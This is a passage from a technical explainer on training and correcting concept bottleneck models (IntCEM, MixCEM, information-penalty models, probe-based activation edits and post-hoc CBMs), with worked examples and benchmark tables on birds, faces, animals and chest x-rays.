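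In a CEM, this also changes what the two vectors for each concept learn. When the software writes a true value of 1, the "inactive" vector c⁻ has no weight in the mixture that f receives, so the task loss adjusts only the "active" vector c⁺. Each vector is then fitted to the case where a person has confirmed the value it represents.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues see two limits in RandInt. It penalizes an error equally however many concepts the software has corrected, so training does not particularly push the network to do better when it gets more corrections. It also treats every concept as equally likely to be corrected, whereas at inference a policy will pick the uncertain and influential ones.

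Random draws also cover a narrow range of situations. If the software decides separately for each of the 28 groups of bird concepts whether to correct it, it will usually correct between five and nine. Then f will almost never be trained on a photograph with nearly all groups corrected, or on one with no corrections, which is the most common case in use.

### IntCEM, step by step

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM) to address both limits. It has the same g and f as a CEM, plus a small learned policy network, π. This network takes the current concept vectors and the mask of concepts already corrected, and outputs a probability for each remaining concept or concept group.

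1. The software draws a starting mask by correcting each concept group with a chance of 25%.
2. It draws T, the number of further corrections. The largest possible T starts at 2 and grows to 6 during training, so that the network first learns reasonable concepts.
3. It runs π, samples a concept from π's probabilities, writes in the true value and repeats this until it has made T corrections.
4. It computes the task loss twice, once with the starting mask and once after the last correction.

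A random choice normally blocks the gradients that training needs. The software avoids this with a Gumbel-Softmax sampler, which adds random noise to π's scores and makes a definite choice, but computes gradients using a smooth approximation of that choice. The mixing formula for a correction is differentiable in the mask, so gradients from the task loss after the last correction can also train π.

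The total loss has three parts:

L = λ_roll·L_roll + L_pred + λ_concept·L_concept

The rollout loss L_roll trains π to imitate Skyline, the policy that uses the true label to find the most helpful next correction. Skyline can be used during training because the labels are known. L_roll is the average, over the T steps, of the negative natural log of the probability that π gave to Skyline's choice.

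The prediction loss combines the two task losses:

L_pred = (ℓ_start + γᵀ·ℓ_end) / (1 + γᵀ)

ℓ_start is the task loss with the starting mask, ℓ_end is the task loss after the last correction, and γ is usually 1.1. Suppose that the software makes three further corrections and the loss falls from 1.2 to 0.3. L_pred is then 0.69. If the loss instead rises from 0.3 to 1.2, L_pred is 0.81, so the network pays more for the same two errors when the larger one comes after the corrections. The emphasis on the final error grows with T. With γ = 1.1 it has 52% of the weight after one correction and 64% after six, and with γ = 1.5 it has 60% and 92%.

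L_concept is the usual concept loss. Raising its weight, λ_concept, makes the concept predictions more accurate but the decision before any corrections less accurate. Raising λ_roll makes the decision improve faster with the first few corrections, but makes both the concept predictions and the uncorrected decision less accurate. On CUB, the average concept AUC was 94.5% for the CEM, 92.5% for an IntCEM with λ_roll = 1 and 89.6% with λ_roll = 5.

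### What IntCEM gained

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested IntCEM on five tasks. In the digit task, each input contains 12 handwritten digits, the concepts identify them, and the label is whether their sum is at least half the possible maximum. A second, incomplete version has concept labels for only 8 of the 12 digits. The bird tasks are CUB and a version of it with 22 concepts. In the CelebA face task, eight attributes define up to 256 classes, but the concepts cover only six of those attributes.

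The baselines were independent, sequential and joint bottlenecks and a CEM that already used RandInt. The table compares IntCEM with that CEM, so it shows the gain over training with random corrections. The columns marked 25% give results after an oracle corrected a quarter of the concept groups (seven on CUB), chosen either at random or by CooP, the policy that combines uncertainty and importance. The digit rows give AUC and the others give accuracy, all in percent.

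| Task | CEM, none | IntCEM, none | CEM, 25% random | IntCEM, 25% random | CEM, 25% CooP | IntCEM, 25% CooP | IntCEM, 25% learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90.1 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 93.8 | 91.1 | 93.2 | 94.8 |
| Digits, incomplete | 86.6 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 90.1 | 91.7 |
| CUB | 79.0 | 78.0 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 89.1 | 94.7 | 94.1 |
| CUB, 22 concepts | 75.5 | 74.7 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
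| CelebA | 31.0 | 38.1 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 38.8 | 50.7 | 47.6 |

Without corrections, IntCEM was about one percentage point less accurate than the CEM on birds and more accurate on the other tasks. With corrections, it was more accurate on every task, although its lead was only half a point on the 22-concept bird task with randomly chosen questions. The lead grew as more questions were answered. Once the oracle had corrected every concept, IntCEM reached 96.5% on the 22-concept bird task and the CEM reached 91.5%. On CelebA, IntCEM reached 70.0% and the CEM 48.1%.

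Independent training did well only when the set of concepts was complete. With every concept corrected, the independent bottleneck reached 99.0% accuracy on CUB but only 69.5% on the 22-concept version. Its accuracy before any corrections was also low in these experiments. It was 44.8% on the 22-concept version and 60.3% on the full set, where Koh and colleagues obtained a much higher 76%.

#### Where the gain came from

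Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe IntCEM's learned policy as equal to or better than CooP. Their results support this on digits, but the policy was slightly worse than CooP on birds (CUB) and three points worse on faces. It did beat a policy trained to imitate Skyline after IntCEM's training had finished. The imitation policy was no better than random order on CUB.

They also trained an IntCEM without the policy, choosing the training corrections at random. When the test corrections were random too, it did about as well as the full IntCEM on four of the five tasks. With a quarter of the CUB groups corrected, for example, both reached 88.5%. It was clearly worse only on CelebA, a dataset of faces, with 33.5% against 42.3%. The paper credits the policy with a significant part of IntCEM's response to corrections, but this comparison shows such a benefit only on CelebA.

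The heavier weight on the final error also made little difference. On CUB, accuracy after corrections hardly changed when γ varied between 0.5 and 2, even though values below 1 give the final error less weight than the first. IntCEM overtook the CEM within five corrections even when λ_roll was 0. The gain on CUB therefore most likely comes from a simpler difference from RandInt. Each IntCEM training step computes the task loss at two levels of correction, so f learns from a wider range of partly corrected inputs. No experiment tests this explanation in isolation.

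IntCEM improved more slowly at inference when its training sequences were short, either because they allowed at most one further correction per step or because 75% of the concepts were already corrected at the start. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues recommend allowing a maximum of 5 to 10 further corrections and giving each concept at most a 50% chance of being corrected at the start.

#### What it costs

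On CUB, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 65 seconds for IntCEM and 41 for the CEM. IntCEM also needed more epochs on average, 224 against 174, so training took about four hours in total instead of two. The number of epochs varied a lot between runs, and some IntCEMs finished sooner than CEMs.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the policy makes up for this later by running up to twice as fast as CooP. However, both take only a few milliseconds, so the difference hardly matters compared with the time a person needs to answer. CooP also requires a search for its weights, which took them up to 45 minutes for one model.

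The method doesn't transfer well to plain bottlenecks. Adding the same losses to a bottleneck that passes probabilities to f made corrections no more helpful than before, and sometimes made the model worse. A bottleneck that passes logits improved after many corrections, but the results were unstable. The paper suggests that writing a constant into a plain bottleneck blocks the gradient from f to g, whereas a corrected CEM concept still passes gradients through c⁺ or c⁻.

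The same property lets information from the image through. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured how much each concept's representation reveals about other concepts. On CUB, this impurity score was 45.9% for IntCEM, 42.5% for the CEM and 21.0% for a joint bottleneck that passes probabilities. They suggest that this leakage may be healthy, and Espinosa Zarlenga defended that view at length in 2026. The view holds only if the information that remains after a correction is reliable.

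### Leakage poisoning

Suppose a radiologist can see a bone spur on a film despite speckled noise, and she corrects the model's prediction. In a plain bottleneck, the software sets the concept to 1, the same value it uses for a clean film. In a CEM, it selects the vector c⁺, which the network computed from the noisy film, so the noise still affects the decision after the correction.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, by a team that overlaps with IntCEM's, studies this problem. The team added noise to test photographs and compared a CEM's concept vectors for noisy and clean photographs. The two sets remained clearly separate even after the oracle had corrected every concept. With every concept corrected, the CEM was much less accurate on the noisy photographs, while a plain bottleneck was equally accurate on both. Any route for information outside the named concepts, including a residual pathway,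 can cause the same problem.

The team asks that, on any test distribution, a model with some concepts corrected by a person be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only the corrected concepts, with that classifier's accuracy measured on ordinary data. A model that falls short would do better to ignore the image and predict from the corrected concepts alone.

#### Turning down the part that depends on the image

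Their remedy is the mixture of concept embeddings model, or MixCEM. It splits each vector into a global part, which is the same for every input, and a residual part r, which the network computes from the image. For the active vector of concept i,

cᵢ⁺ = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ))·rᵢ⁺(x)

and the inactive vector has the same form. H is the entropy, measured here in bits so that its maximum is 1. In the team's experiments, concept predictions were much less certain on noisy inputs, so high entropy serves as a sign that the residual may be corrupted.

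In an invented example, the global vector for "spur present" is (2, 0). On a clean film, the residual is (0.5, 1) and g predicts a spur with a probability of 0.95. The entropy is 0.29, so the residual is multiplied by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 and the vector is (2.36, 0.71). On a noisy film, the residual is (−3, 4) and g predicts 0.60. The entropy is 0.97, so the residual is multiplied by only 0.03 and the vector is (1.91, 0.12). Without this scaling, the noisy film's vector would be (−1, 4), even after the radiologist confirmed the spur.

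The scaling has to use g's original probability, because a corrected value of 0 or 1 has zero entropy and would restore the whole residual. The method fails if the shift makes g confidently wrong, because the entropy is then low. The team therefore recalibrates each concept's probability on validation data after training.

Training adds three things to the usual joint loss:

- a prior loss, which is the task loss computed from the global vectors alone, with every concept set to its true value
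- RandInt, at a rate of 25%
- random deletion of residuals, so that f can work without them

The prior loss is close to the endpoint loss that penalises errors after full correction, but it also removes everything specific to the image. It seems to account for much of MixCEM's response to corrections. RandInt added much less to MixCEM than it had to the CEM, and MixCEM still responded strongly to corrections even without the concept loss.

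#### Results on normal and shifted inputs

Without corrections, MixCEM was about as accurate as the CEM on ordinary test data for the two bird tasks. It scored 76.5% to the CEM's 76.7% with the full set of concepts, and 74.5% to 74.4% with 22 concepts. It was 1 to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the CEM on the animal photographs of AwA2 and on CIFAR-10. With corrections in random order, MixCEM matched or beat IntCEM on ordinary inputs.

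The benefit was larger on shifted inputs. The team corrupted up to 10% of the colour values in each test image with black and white specks. On a version of AwA2 with only nine concepts, corrections gave MixCEM up to about 48% higher accuracy than the CEM and 41% higher than IntCEM. MixCEM stayed close to or above the minimum standard on most tasks. The exceptions were CIFAR-10 and a short part of the CelebA curve, where the team blames noisy concept labels.

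Results were similar under other shifts. When the team shrank test images to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM led the CEM and IntCEM by up to 20 percentage points. When models trained on handwritten digits were tested on photographs of house numbers, MixCEM's AUC after full correction was about 31 points higher than the CEM's, 7 higher than IntCEM's and 3 higher than that of ProbCBM, which also uses global vectors.

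On TravelingBirds, a set of bird photographs with altered backgrounds, ProbCBM and the plain and hybrid bottleneck models were more accurate than MixCEM before any corrections when the full concept set was available. With 22 concepts, MixCEM was the most accurate, and after full correction it led IntCEM by more than 10 points.

The scaling also does not protect a decision that nobody corrects. On the 22-concept bird task, 5% noise in the photographs reduced uncorrected accuracy from about 74.5% for both models to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the CEM. If the noise hides a feature from the person too, she cannot correct that concept, and its residual may still do harm. When the concept set was incomplete, MixCEM did not always recover its normal accuracy even with full correction.

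MixCEM trains faster than IntCEM, though the gap varies by task. On CUB, an epoch took 50 seconds for MixCEM, 54 for IntCEM and 30 for CEM. On the 22-concept version of CUB, the times were 26, 36 and 26 seconds. At inference, MixCEM averages the predictions from 50 versions of the concept vectors, each with different residuals deleted. This adds only about 4% to the running time, but the output can differ slightly between runs on the same image.

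### Penalising information in the concept values

Instead of limiting leaked information when an input looks unusual, training can discourage it everywhere. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty on I(X; C), the information that the predicted concepts carry about the input. In their notation, Z stands for the hidden features from which the network predicts the concepts, and training maximises

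I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β·I(X; C)

The first two terms keep the concepts well supported by the features and useful for predicting the label. The weight β must be chosen carefully because a correct concept value is itself information about the image, so a penalty that removed all of I(X; C) would also remove the information that a bone spur is present. Galliamov and colleagues tried six values of β without a conclusive result and used 0.5 throughout.

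The method has two versions. One estimates I(X; C) directly, and the other replaces it with a bound based on entropies. The bounded version was unstable at first, probably because the gradient of the concept entropy disturbed the image encoder. Once that gradient was blocked, it worked about as well as the other version. The table gives accuracy on CUB and a leakage score (lower is better) that measures how much individual concepts reveal about others.

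| Model | Accuracy, no penalty | Bounded | Estimated | Leakage, no penalty | Bounded | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% | 68.9% | 69.1% | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| IntCEM | 75.9% | 77.8% | 77.3% | 8.7 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

The penalty reduced leakage in the soft bottleneck and in IntCEM, but barely changed it in the hard independent one, which had little to begin with. Accuracy gains were larger on aPY, a dataset of objects with labelled attributes, where the soft joint model rose from 79.7% to 86.0% with the estimated version of the penalty. On AwA2, accuracy rose or fell by at most about a point. All the bird models are weak compared with those in other work. Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck reached about 80% on the same task, so a better training recipe can matter more than the penalty.

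To plot the intervention curves, Galliamov and colleagues corrected concept groups in random order and averaged five repeats. They report that accuracy rose steadily for the penalised models. The soft joint bottleneck's accuracy dipped in the middle of the sequence, while hard bottlenecks started much lower and improved slowly until the oracle had corrected many groups. IntCEM and the autoregressive model, which predicts concepts one after another, gained the most from the penalty.

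The soft joint model's results on birds cast doubt on the claim of steady improvement. Its average accuracy over the curve was 54.4% without the penalty and 65.6% with the bounded version, but a curve that starts at 72.7% and rises with every correction cannot average 65.6%. Either these models started lower than the ones in the accuracy table, or some corrections still made them worse. On AwA2 the averages were 84.8% and 91.5%, which is consistent with a steady rise.

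Galliamov and colleagues also replaced some of the 112 bird concepts with random ones. The penalised models kept their advantage with up to 32 random concepts but lost it with 64.

Training with the penalty never gives f a corrected value. Like the minimal CBM, which pulls each logit towards fixed targets, the penalty relies on cleaner concept values to make corrections work better. Other losses don't address corrections. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou train g's features to predict the label directly as well as the concepts, and add a loss that separates the features of images with different concept values. This raised accuracy on CUB from 80.1% for a joint bottleneck to 84.1%, but higher accuracy without corrections doesn't show that the model will respond well to them.

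### Choosing a training method

The choice of training method depends most on the concept set. If the true concepts nearly determine the label, independent training is a strong default, because noise in the image cannot affect a fully corrected decision. However, independent training gives lower accuracy on cases that nobody corrects. When important concepts are missing, an independently trained bottleneck stays inaccurate even after full correction, so a concept embedding model trained with RandInt is a better choice. RandInt adds almost nothing to the training time.

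Whether IntCEM is worth using depends on how often people will correct concepts. On CUB it lost about one point without corrections and gained 5.6 points when CooP chose seven groups to correct. It is therefore better overall if people correct seven groups on more than about 15% of the photographs. If they correct fewer photographs, RandInt is enough. A team can also leave out the learned policy, train with random sequences of corrections and use CooP or concept uncertainty at inference. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not report that combination, so a team would need to compare it with the full IntCEM, especially on a task as hard as CelebA.

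IntCEM is a risky choice where wrong answers are likely, because its accuracy falls sharply when the corrections are false.

MixCEM suits tasks where the concept set is incomplete and inputs may differ from the training data, such as films from a new scanner, as long as people can still read them. Its designers suggest weights of 1 for the concept and prior losses, deleting half the residuals, and RandInt at 25%. Before relying on it, a team can apply the expected kinds of blur or noise to labelled test cases and check that g's predictions become less certain, because otherwise the scaling has no effect.

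An information penalty is most suitable for a soft joint bottleneck whose users need each number to represent its concept and little else. The evidence that it improves corrections comes from one paper with some inconsistent figures, so a team should compare intervention curves with and without the penalty on its own data. The penalty may also remove information that the decision needs if the concept set is incomplete.

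## Correcting a network that was not built around concepts

The training methods described so far all need a network with a concept layer. Most networks don't have one, because their developers trained them to predict the label directly from the input.

Researchers usually look for a concept in such a network with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from hidden activations. Koh and colleagues argued in 2020 that probes do not make corrections possible. Even if a weighted sum of neurons predicts bone spurs well, they wrote, it is unclear how to edit the activations to change only the network's assessment of the spurs.

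The probes also predicted concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models did. On CUB, linear probes on a standard network got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, against about 3% for the bottleneck models. On the knee x-rays, the root mean square error was 0.68 for the probes and 0.53 for the bottleneck models, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1. Probes on a self-explaining neural network, a design intended to be easier to interpret, did no better on the x-rays.

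### The nearest activations that fit the answer

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed an answer to the objection. They make the smallest change to the activations that brings the probe into agreement with the person. They split a trained network at a hidden layer. The layers up to that point, h, turn the input x into activations z = h(x), and the remaining layers, t, turn z into the decision. A correction then takes three steps:

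1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from z, using a small set of cases with concept labels. This happens once.
2. When a person supplies concept values c′, find the activations z′ closest to z at which the probe outputs c′.
3. Run t on z′ to get the new decision.

In its exact form, step 2 minimises d(z, z′) subject to q(z′) = c′, where d is a distance, usually Euclidean. The vector c′ holds the person's answers and, for every concept she did not answer, the probe's prediction. The search is therefore meant to leave the other concepts unchanged, which addresses the 2020 objection to the extent that the probe can detect changes in them.

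A probe's probability never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so a yes/no answer cannot satisfy the constraint exactly. Laguna and colleagues minimise a softer version:

λ·L_c(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

L_c is the concept loss, which is small when the probe's output is close to c′, the concept values the person supplied. λ sets the weight on matching those values relative to staying near z. The software finds z′ by gradient descent, starting from z. This takes seconds on a graphics card for a whole batch of inputs, whereas correcting a plain bottleneck only requires overwriting a number.

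### A linear example

In an invented example, the hidden layer has two neurons with activations (1, 2), and the probe for a bone spur has weights (0.6, 0.8) and bias −3. The probe's logit is 0.6·1 + 0.8·2 − 3 = −0.8, a probability of 0.31. A radiologist answers that the spur is present, and the software sets a target logit of +2, a probability of 0.88.

The shortest way to raise the logit of a linear probe is to move along its weights. The logit has to rise by 2.8, and the squared weights add up to 1, so

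z′ = (1, 2) + 2.8·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.68, 4.24)

The effect on the decision depends on the layers that follow. The table shows two possible output layers, each computing a logit for severe arthritis as a weighted sum of the activations.

| Output weights | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 0 | 0.56 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The second output layer does not respond because its weights are at right angles to the probe's: 0.8·0.6 − 0.6·0.8 = 0. The probe can detect the spur from information in the hidden layer, but the decision does not depend on that information. An accurate probe is therefore no evidence that a correction will have any effect.

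The softer objective also requires a choice of how far to move, which is set by λ. If d is the squared distance, λ = 0.8 raises the spur's logit only from −0.80 to −0.55, and λ = 10 raises it to 0.78. Reaching +2 takes a λ of about 47. The right value depends on the network, and λ plays much the same role as the choice of percentile when someone corrects a bottleneck that passes logits.

The objection from 2020 still partly holds, as a second concept shows. Suppose the probe for joint space narrowing has weights (0.8, 0.6) and bias −3, so its logit is −1.0 at the original activations. The edit for the spur raises it to 1.69, although the radiologist has not mentioned narrowing. The activations that raise the spur's logit to +2 and keep narrowing at −1.0 are (−5, 10), a move of 10 units instead of 2.8. There the first output layer gives a logit of −10 instead of 0.56, so confirming the spur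 reduces the predicted probability of severe arthritis to almost zero.

A real layer has hundreds of neurons, so concepts can more easily have separate directions. When two probes do overlap, minimizing the softer objective gives a compromise that changes both concepts somewhat.

### Measuring and improving the response

Laguna and colleagues define the intervenability of a network as the average fall in task loss after a correction:

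E[ L(t(z), y) − L(t(z′), y) ]

The average is over cases and over corrections drawn by a chosen strategy, such as replacing a random half of the probe's predictions with true values. A positive value means that corrections help on average. This average is the harm defined by Verghese and colleagues, with the sign reversed and averaged over sets of concepts. In the linear example, if the patient's arthritis is severe, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.45 with the first output layer, so this case contributes 0.24. It contributes nothing with the second layer.

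A low value can have several explanations. Laguna and colleagues point out that a network should not respond to concepts that do not predict the label, and that true values add little when the activations already match them almost perfectly. The value also depends on the strategy for choosing concepts. Interpreting a low value therefore also requires knowing how accurate the probe is and how well the concepts alone predict the label.

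Because the measure is differentiable, it can serve as a training loss. The general form is

(1 − β)·L(t(h(x)), y) + β·L(t(z′), y)

In their experiments, Laguna and colleagues set β to 1, which leaves only the loss after a correction, and update only the later layers t. The activations z do not change, so the probe stays valid and other systems that use the same activations are unaffected. For each batch, they compute z, replace a random half of the probe's predictions with true values, find z′ and adjust t to reduce the loss.

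One training step on the unresponsive output layer, using the same patient with severe arthritis as the label and a learning rate of 0.1, changes the weights from (0.8, −0.6) to about (0.96, −0.35). The same correction, which had no effect before, would now raise the output logit by 0.84. Over many patients, the weight along the probe's direction will keep growing only if spurs help to predict the grade.

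The fine-tuned network is a different model from the original. If deleting a spur changes its decision, that shows how the new layers use spurs, but not how the original network reached its grades.

### What the edit achieved

Laguna and colleagues tested the method on synthetic tabular data and six image datasets. The synthetic data had 50,000 cases with 1,500 input features and 30 concepts. In one version these concepts fully determined the label, and in the other the label also depended on 90 hidden concepts. The image datasets were AwA2 (animals), CUB (birds), CIFAR-10, ImageNet, and two sets of chest x-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a language model wrote the concepts and CLIP labelled the images with them.

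The experiments compared the fine-tuned network with the original network, a jointly trained CBM and a post-hoc CBM, which adds a concept layer to an already trained network. Two other baselines also used the concept labels for fine-tuning. Multi-task fine-tuning trains the network to predict the concepts as well as the label, and corrections are made with the same activation edit. Concept-augmented fine-tuning gives the later layers the concept values as extra inputs, with 0.5 for any value not supplied.

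The table summarises how the decisions responded as the oracle corrected more concepts.

| Data | Untouched network | Fine-tuned for intervenability | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, complete concepts | improved, far less than the CBM | improved about as much as the CBM | slightly behind the fine-tuned network |
| Artificial, hidden concepts | improved, and beat the CBM | improved more | got worse |
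| AwA2 | improved | beat the CBM | improved strongly |
| CUB | improved | improved considerably more | behind the fine-tuned network |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | improved | best of the methods | behind the fine-tuned network |
| Chest x-rays | no improvement | beat the CBM | slight gain, none or a loss |

Multi-task and concept-augmented fine-tuning did worse than fine-tuning for intervenability. On the artificial data with hidden concepts, both gained less from corrections than the network that had not been fine-tuned. The gain from fine-tuning for intervenability therefore came from training on edited activations, not from the concept labels alone.

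The next table gives the AUC before any correction. The artificial data are the version with complete concepts.

| Data | Concepts, probe on untouched network | Concepts, CBM | Label, untouched | Label, CBM | Label, post-hoc CBM | Label, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.716 | 0.837 | 0.686 | 0.713 | 0.707 | 0.695 |
| AwA2 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
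| CIFAR-10 | 0.713 | – | 0.879 | – | 0.888 | 0.873 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.789 | 0.765 | 0.801 | 0.808 |

The gap that Koh and colleagues found between probes and bottlenecks appeared on the artificial data but nearly vanished on the animals and the MIMIC-CXR x-rays. Some gap remained on the x-rays, where the CBM scored 0.224 and the probe 0.170 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to finding rare concepts.

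On these four datasets, the fine-tuned network was about as accurate as the original when no one corrected it. On CUB, however, the fine-tuned network and the post-hoc CBM were both visibly worse than the original network until someone made corrections. Laguna and colleagues blame a weak association between the bird concepts and the network's activations. Setting β to 1 may also contribute, because the later layers then train only on edited activations. A smaller β would keep some of the ordinary loss, but it would also change the earlier layers, so the probe would need retraining.

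Fine-tuning also made the predicted probabilities more accurate. The Brier score, which measures error in probabilities, fell from 0.460 to 0.285 on the artificial data and from 0.444 to 0.314 on MIMIC-CXR.

#### How many labelled cases it needs

On the artificial data with complete concepts, Laguna and colleagues reduced the labelled set in steps from 10,000 cases to 50. Corrections to the fine-tuned network became only moderately less effective, while corrections to the post-hoc CBM and to a CBM trained on the same few cases became much less effective. The CBM trained on the full training set needed concept labels for 30,000 cases.

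They did not repeat this test on images, where the probes and the fine-tuning used a full validation set of about 7,500 photographs for AwA2 and 5,400 x-rays for MIMIC-CXR. Fifty cases may be too few for a chest finding that appears in one in a hundred x-rays.

#### Settings that changed the result

Larger values of λ made corrections more effective, but they also moved the activations further from those the network normally produces. On the artificial data, the edited activations mostly stayed among the original ones at λ = 0.2, but many lay outside them at λ = 0.4. The main experiments used 0.8, which Laguna and colleagues did not tune. Fine-tuning may therefore help partly because it adapts the later layers to unfamiliar activations.

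The distance measure mattered for the untouched networks. With cosine distance, which compares directions and ignores length, corrections slightly lowered the AUC on AwA2. Fine-tuned networks did equally well with either distance. Non-linear probes gave larger gains than the linear ones used in the main experiments. On AwA2, correcting the most uncertain concepts first worked better than correcting concepts in random order. On the artificial data the order made no difference, since all the concepts were about equally hard to predict and equally useful.

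#### What the corrections gave away

The oracle's answers were unusually informative on several of these datasets. In AwA2, as in CUB, every image of a class has the same concept values. On ImageNet, the 100 concepts were the ones most closely associated with the label within each of 25 clusters. Their values came from CLIP, so a "correction" there supplied another model's prediction about the image.

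On the chest x-rays, the label (any finding or none) and the 13 concepts came from the same report. Confirming pneumonia establishes that there is a finding, so a doctor could override the model's label without editing any concept. Laguna and colleagues note that overriding is always possible in principle, and that concept corrections are for tasks where the user does not know how the concepts combine into the decision. The x-ray task does not test that situation well, but it does show that an accurate probe does not guarantee that corrections will help. The untouched networks did not improve even though the corrected concepts nearly determined the label.

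### Inserting a bottleneck after training

A post-hoc CBM keeps the early layers of a trained network and replaces the rest with a bottleneck. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) learn a direction in the activations for each concept, usually from 50 pairs of images with and without it. These images need not come from the network's training data. The concept's score is the length of the activation vector along that direction. The researchers then train a sparse linear layer, which uses few concepts per class, to predict the label from the scores.

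When there are no labelled images of a concept, CLIP's encoding of the concept's name can serve as the direction. This works for everyday concepts such as "thorns" but less well for specialised ones such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

In the linear example, the activations (1, 2) consist of 2.2 units along the spur direction (0.6, 0.8) and −0.4 units along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). A post-hoc CBM with this one concept keeps only the 2.2. The nearest-activation edit changes the 2.2 to 5.0 but keeps the −0.4, so whatever else the network has detected still reaches the decision.

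Discarding the rest of the activations lowers accuracy when the concepts leave out information the task needs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore added a hybrid version, PCBM-h, whose residual layer computes a second prediction from the full activations and adds it to the first. The first three rows of the table give accuracy and the last two give AUC, all in percent.

| Task | Original network | Post-hoc CBM | With residual |
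|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| CUB | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| Skin lesions, second collection (ISIC) | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

The post-hoc CBM nearly matched the original network on the first set of skin lesions using eight concepts. On CUB, an ordinary CBM needed about 20 times as many concept annotations as the post-hoc CBM to perform equally well.

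In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method, a user permanently edits the model by deleting a concept's weight for a class, which changes the score of every later image of that class. In their study, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers each edited models for nine tasks where a misleading cue had accompanied one class in training, such as a cat in every picture of a keyboard. They took about 34 seconds per task and deleted 3.65 concepts on average. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. Retraining on images without the cue raised it to 82.4%.

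Reducing a concept's weight for every patient makes sense when a fault recurs, but not when a radiologist recognises a single spur as an artefact.

#### The residual that stays behind

The residual layer in PCBM-h weakened the effect of permanent edits in a controlled test. Yuksekgonul and colleagues deleted the known misleading concept and rescaled the remaining weights. The plain post-hoc CBM gained 9.3 points and PCBM-h, the hybrid, gained only 5.8, because information about the concept remained in the residual. When Laguna and colleagues corrected single cases, adding a residual layer raised accuracy slightly but did not change how fast it improved.

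In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) let a correction update the residual too. They give the concepts and 20 residual variables one joint normal distribution, and add a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's endpoint loss to training. As in an SCBM, a correction then shifts every variable that correlates with the corrected concept, including the residual variables.

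Adjusting the residual when a concept is corrected could in principle repair the example by Verghese and colleagues, in which setting a concept to its true value made f use the residual incorrectly. In that example, when the concept rose, the residual had to fall for some inputs and rise for others. Marcou and colleagues predict a separate covariance matrix for each image, which can represent both cases. With a single matrix for all images, the two cases would average to zero and the residual would not change.

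They report that their model, given incomplete concept sets, classified birds and animals more accurately than the competing models, and that corrections still worked. However, it has to learn the residual and the covariance during training, so it does not help with a network that is already trained. The post-hoc covariance of Hoffmann and colleagues works on trained models, but only those that already have a bottleneck.

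### Who supplies the correction in later work

The method of Laguna and colleagues lets a person supply any concept value for a single case. In some later methods for networks without labelled concepts, software chooses the value instead.

In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) object that editing through a probe repairs one case at a time and needs extra labelled data. Their method finds classes that the network often confuses and trains a small linear concept model to imitate the network on them. It then deletes the concepts that contributed most to wrong decisions on validation images, and trains the original network to imitate the edited concept model. The largest gain in accuracy was 2.64%. The method does not involve human judgements about images, so it cannot use what a radiologist sees in a particular one.

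*Chat-CBM* (2025) calls direct user corrections nearly infeasible in existing bottlenecks that learn without concept labels. It instead uses a language model to predict the class from the concepts, so a user can emphasise, remove or add a concept in words. In a test on datasets without concept labels, a second language model played the user and changed one concept at a time. Within five changes, the system overtook the baselines trained on all the data. The simulated user knew the correct class, so hints about the answer may explain some of the gain. In 2026, Shi and colleagues showed that numerical corrections can work in bottlenecks that learn without concept labels, if someone tunes the size of the offsets added to concept activations.

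### When to retrofit

Editing the activations of an existing network is the better choice when the training data have no concept labels or when retraining is impractical. Laguna and colleagues used layers of Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They could not train a CBM on top of it, but fine-tuning the last layers took between ten minutes and an hour. Editing activations also suits tasks with an incomplete concept set, since the activations keep information that the concepts miss.

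Building a bottleneck is better when concept labels exist for the whole training set and nearly determine the decision. The concept predictions are then likely to be more accurate, and a correction replaces exactly what the decision uses. A bottleneck is also the only one of these options that suits users who need to know that nothing outside the listed concepts affected the result. In a network with edited activations, the rest of the hidden layer still affects it. A post-hoc CBM's final layer also uses only the listed concepts, and it needs much less labelling, but its concept scores can leak information, and corrections made it worse on some of the tests above.

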